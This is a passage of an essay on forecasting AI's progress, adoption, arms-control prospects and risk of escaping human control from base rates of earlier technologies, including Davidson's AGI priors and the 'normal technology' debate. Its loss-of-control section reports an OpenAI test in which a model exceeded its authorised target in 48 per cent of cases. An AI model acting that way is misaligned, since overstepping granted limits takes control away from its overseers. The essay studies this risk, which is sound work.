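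Adding the two columns now would not help much. If past cases barely vary on a feature, a regression can't estimate the feature's slope reliably, and rescaling it for similarity weighting means dividing by a standard deviation close to zero.

Scores for what AI can do also go out of date quickly. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems that Epoch AI uses to test models. The best score was about 5 per cent when the set launched in July 2025. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). A one-point change in a score was enough to move the forecast for T substantially, and AI crossed almost the whole Tier 4 scale in 14 months. The Tier 4 score can hardly rise further, so it will now look stable even if AI keeps improving.

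Features of AI itself, such as how easily an inspector can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, probably change more slowly. But even features of this kind changed for five of Vaynman and Volpe's technologies, so each of AI's scores needs a date.

Neither Vaynman and Volpe nor Vermeer reports a figure for how well coders agree on the judged features, so the level of agreement is unknown. Even measured scores can differ between reports. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar games. ARC Prize, which runs the test, reports 62.7 per cent in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, using its standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games.

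It also matters which ability is scored, because a single score for "AI capability" can hide differences between abilities. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra has the record on Epoch AI's mathematics index but scores 164 on its software engineering index, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

There are also too few past cases for the number of features people want to include. Vermeer covers four technologies and four traits. A regression on all four traits would have to estimate an intercept and four slopes from four cases, so infinitely many sets of slopes would fit perfectly. Vaynman and Volpe cover more cases, but only seven of their 29 episodes ended without an agreement, which is a small sample for learning what prevents one.

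The cases are also not independent. Vermeer chose his precedents largely because influential people had already proposed copying them. If governments model an AI agency on the nuclear agency, the nuclear outcome will help cause the AI outcome as well as provide evidence about it. Gilboa and colleagues warned against using their formula for wars for much the same reason.

### Speed of adoption

Adoption is the outcome with the best historical data. The PC and the internet are close comparisons, and Comin and Hobijn's data cover more than 100 technologies. Researchers can also measure adoption in roughly the same way for each technology, as the share of people or firms that use it. A weighted base rate is therefore meaningful for forecasting, for example, how long AI use will take to spread from half of all workers to nine in ten.

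The record omits at least one feature that favoured AI, which is that people already had the equipment to use it. A forecaster could add a column for how much new equipment each technology required, and many past technologies would have useful scores on it.

Most organisations already use AI, which leaves little to forecast about whether they will adopt it. International Business Times' *AI's Next Infrastructure Question* (2026) cites a Stanford report that puts adoption at 88 per cent in 2025. That figure does not show how much of an organisation's work depends on AI, since a firm where one team uses a chatbot and a firm that has reorganised itself around AI may both count as adopters. Forecasts of the share of working hours that involve AI would be more useful, but comparable records for older technologies are probably much sparser.

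Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, argues that people are taking up generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable". That supports forecasting its adoption from the record of earlier technologies, at least while adoption means that a person decides to use a tool. The record has no equivalent for AI agents that start other agents without anyone choosing them, so forecasts about those agents should not use its base rate.

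### International limits

A forecast about AI treaties depends on how much of Vaynman and Volpe's record the forecaster uses. States reached an agreement in 22 of the 29 episodes, or 76 per cent. Among the 11 hard-to-distinguish technologies, counting each period separately, the rate is 36 per cent. In AI's own row it is one in five. A similarity function that gives full weight to that row and less to the other hard-to-distinguish episodes would produce a figure between 20 and 36 per cent. The uncertainty is much wider than that range because there are so few cases, and the usual 95 per cent interval for one success in five runs from about 1 to 72 per cent.

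These rates also estimate only how likely states are to reach any agreement at all, even an unverified one like the Biological Weapons Convention. A forecaster who wants to know whether states will accept an enforceable limit would have to score the 29 episodes again, using a stricter outcome.

Since AI in general would probably not have qualified for Vaynman and Volpe's record, the record is a better guide to a particular weapon, such as a drone that picks its own targets. Even for the drone, autonomy is missing from the recorded features and could push the forecast either way. Governments may be more eager to limit a weapon they fear losing control of, or less willing to give up one that reacts faster than people can. We can't tell from the 29 episodes which effect is stronger. A forecast of 20 to 36 per cent seems a reasonable starting point for the drone, but someone who knows the negotiations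 should be willing to move a long way from it. I would put little weight on any of these figures for a general limit on AI.

### Davidson's forecast of general AI

Forecasters have also used base rates to estimate when AI will gain some capability. The most detailed attempt, now mainly of historical interest, is Davidson's (2021) *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Davidson asked when someone would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagined a person who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and who has since learned only how much work went into the field and that nobody has developed AGI.

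Davidson started from Laplace's rule, with its two imaginary cases. After 64 years without AGI, it gives a chance of 1 in 66 for the next year and 20 per cent for the 16 years to the end of 2036. He thought this much too high, because the same rule would have given researchers a 50 per cent chance of success in their first year. He replaced that 50 per cent with a smaller chance, 1/N. On his preferred settings, the chance of success within the next m years, after n years of failure, works out as

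m / (N + n + m − 1).

Setting N to 2 gives Laplace's 16/81, or 20 per cent. Setting it to 300 gives 16/379, or 4.2 per cent.

To choose N, Davidson looked at four reference classes. The third column of the table applies the formula to his estimates.

| Reference class | Chance of success in the first year | AGI by 2036 | How informative Davidson found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Cautious estimate 1 in 300, optimistic 1 in 50 | 4% or 12% | Most |
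| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1 in 130 | Below 8% | Somewhat |
| High-impact technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1 in 100 | Below 9% | Weakly |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 | 6% | Least |

The evidence for most of these estimates is thin, as Davidson acknowledged. For ambitious technologies, he listed 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years, and then tried to correct for having selected successes. The limit of 1 in 130 assumes that history contains two transformative developments. The conjectures had the best data, but he doubted that proving one was much like building AGI. He settled on about 1 in 300 without a formula to combine the classes.

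He then counted attempts in researcher-years instead of calendar years, which raised the central forecast from 4 to 8 per cent, and in the computing power used to develop AI, which raised it to 15 per cent. Both forecasts were higher because he expected these quantities to grow quickly. He gave each of the three versions a weight of 30 per cent and gave the remaining 10 per cent to the possibility that AGI can never be built. The weighted average is 8 per cent. His full calculation, which also adjusts the weights for the failure to build AGI so far, gives about 8 per cent by 2036 and 20 per cent by 2100. Other settings he found plausible gave from 1 to 18 per cent by 2036.

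Davidson's method resembles similarity weighting, except that he judged the relevance of whole classes instead of calculating a distance for each case. He acknowledged setting the final weights by intuition and invited readers to try their own. Nobody can score the forecast for 2036 yet, but the rate for mathematical problems has since changed a great deal.

### Thirty-two problems in six months

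djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most discussed, 32 fell in the six months to early December 2026, during a wave of AI results. The earlier record for a full year was four. In November, for example, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's internal Claude models.

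Fewer of these problems were solved between 1992 and 2025 than in those six months. The old rate was therefore below one a year, or at most about 0.46 per six months, and the new rate is about 70 times as high. Davidson's figure of 1 in 170 a year would imply about 0.3 solutions per 100 problems in six months, although it comes from a different list of conjectures.

Similarity weighting could not have forecast this, because no past year had more than four solutions and a weighted average of those years cannot exceed four. A regression trend fitted to those years would have forecast far too few.

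The historical rate depends on how many serious attempts people make and how often an attempt succeeds. Both changed slowly while humans did all the solving, and nobody had a reason to record who the solver was, but AI has changed both. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes how OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 open problems and in October released results on 372 of them. Each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary computing. Only 21 per cent of the results were counterexamples, so the model's successes were not limited to one convenient kind of problem.

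With a column for the solver, the forecaster could have seen that 2026 had no precedent in the data, because the entry for every earlier year would have been "human". For the same reason, the column would not have improved the estimate. Someone watching the Tier 4 scores could have seen that the old rate might soon stop holding, even without knowing how large the change would be.

The size of the change varies greatly by field. *Q* (2026), an August note on how far AI had accelerated discovery, found a sharp rise in reported software vulnerabilities. For cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, the count went from nine in all of 2025 to 36 by late June 2026, about eight times the earlier rate. The note found no clear acceleration in optimisation problems, such as improving the chess program Stockfish. It found some acceleration in mathematics but described the evidence from lists of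 famous problems as weak, an assessment that was badly out of date four months later.

A forecaster can compile a new record of problems attempted by AI, but must still choose a reference class. OpenAI's 372 results from about 4,000 problems give a rate of 9 per cent. Counting only the 63 per cent of results that are full solutions lowers the rate to 6 per cent, while an earlier OpenAI announcement had a rate of 45 per cent. The results are also far from independent, because they come from one company's work and four papers in the release cite a new theorem on the Riemann zeta function from another paper in it.

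Applying the 70-fold increase to AGI would be a mistake. Jacob Hilton argues in *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* that AI could far exceed people at mathematics while automating relatively little else. Mathematics is unusually easy to practise and grade because computers can check formal proofs. The lesson for AGI is that rates per year can fail when the work done each year changes. Davidson's versions based on researchers and computing power were a sensible response to that problem, though they still assume that past effort is a guide to future effort.

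A weighted base rate is most useful for forecasting the arrival of a capability over short periods and for tasks that similar AI systems have recently attempted many times. The closest class for AGI has 11 loosely comparable technologies, none of which could take over the research that produced it, so a rate from that class is a weak starting point.

### Loss of human control

No past technology has escaped human control in the sense that people worry about with AI, so the similarity formula gives this outcome a probability of 0 per cent. Under Laplace's rule, the probability depends mainly on how many past technologies the forecaster lists. It is 1 in 26 for a list of 24 and 1 in 102 for a list of 100.

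A longer list of technologies like steam engines and microprocessors would not be more reassuring, because they had no means of taking control. They lacked the features that would make it possible, which are acting autonomously and contributing to one's own development. Other reference classes include agents with plans of their own, such as invading armies or employees who defraud their employers, but these differ from AI in almost every other respect. A weighted base rate therefore has no useful meaning for forecasting whether AI will take control.

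Forecasters can still measure some of the steps that might lead to a loss of control. OpenAI tested whether models given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond their authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none of the cases. These rates are useful for comparing models, but they changed completely between one model and its successor. To estimate the probability of losing control from them, forecasters need a theory of how small failures could become an irreversible one, and of whether a more capable model would behave the same way outside a test.

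### Is AI a normal technology?

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend comparing AI with earlier technologies. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so they are not arguing that AI will have small effects. They mostly treat features outside the AI system as decisive, namely how quickly people learn to use it, organisations change and governments reform their rules.

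Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, describes the many steps between a new capability and its effects on society. Developers must turn models into products, users must learn to work with them, and institutions may have to reorganise. Air traffic control, for instance, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think that neither a new breakthrough nor a disappointing model should change anyone's mind about their view.

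Narayanan and Kapoor's opponents think the range of AI's abilities is decisive. In *AI is not a normal technology*, theahura (2026) thinks the dispute depends on whether AI will eventually do everything people can do, including managing other AIs. If it does, slow human learning may no longer hold it back. Narayanan and Kapoor say that a central question for the writer Scott Alexander is whether AI can repeatedly improve itself.

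The two sides are in effect using different similarity functions. Narayanan and Kapoor put most of the weight on features that AI shares with electricity, while their opponents put it on features that no earlier technology had to any great degree. Past cases can't show which weights are right, because they barely vary on the features the opponents emphasize.

Recent evidence gives each side some support. A mathematical proof needs no customers and no change in the law, so an increase in AI's ability produced results almost immediately. With software vulnerabilities, there are more steps between ability and effect. According to figures from the security company VulnCheck, quoted in the August note, the number of vulnerabilities disclosed in the first half of 2026 was 45 per cent higher than in the previous six months, but the number known to have been exploited rose by only 10 per cent. That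 fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account, although the gap may close because exploitation can come months or years after disclosure.

Their position has also moved. In the 2025 guide, they said that their framework would hold even if AI began to improve itself. In July 2026, Narayanan's *What will be left for us to work on?* defended the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through self-improvement, but still denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) includes the prospects of self-improvement among the subjects that need more evidence, while maintaining that human and organisational change will set the pace.

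Narayanan and Kapoor have the better case on adoption and economic effects over the next few years, because people and organisations still make most of the kinds of decisions described in the record of earlier technologies. That record is much less useful for forecasting loss of control. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can control AI without first aligning its goals with human ones, and that this doesn't seem particularly hard. Their claim is about how safeguards work, so counting earlier technologies can't support it. If AI is outside past experience, a low base rate is no longer reassuring, but their opponents still need evidence about AI itself to support a high probability of disaster.

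Some of that evidence may come from predictions that Narayanan and Kapoor have already made. They expect that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If both predictions clearly failed, that would strengthen theahura's case that AI's abilities will keep spreading, but it would not show how quickly institutions would respond.
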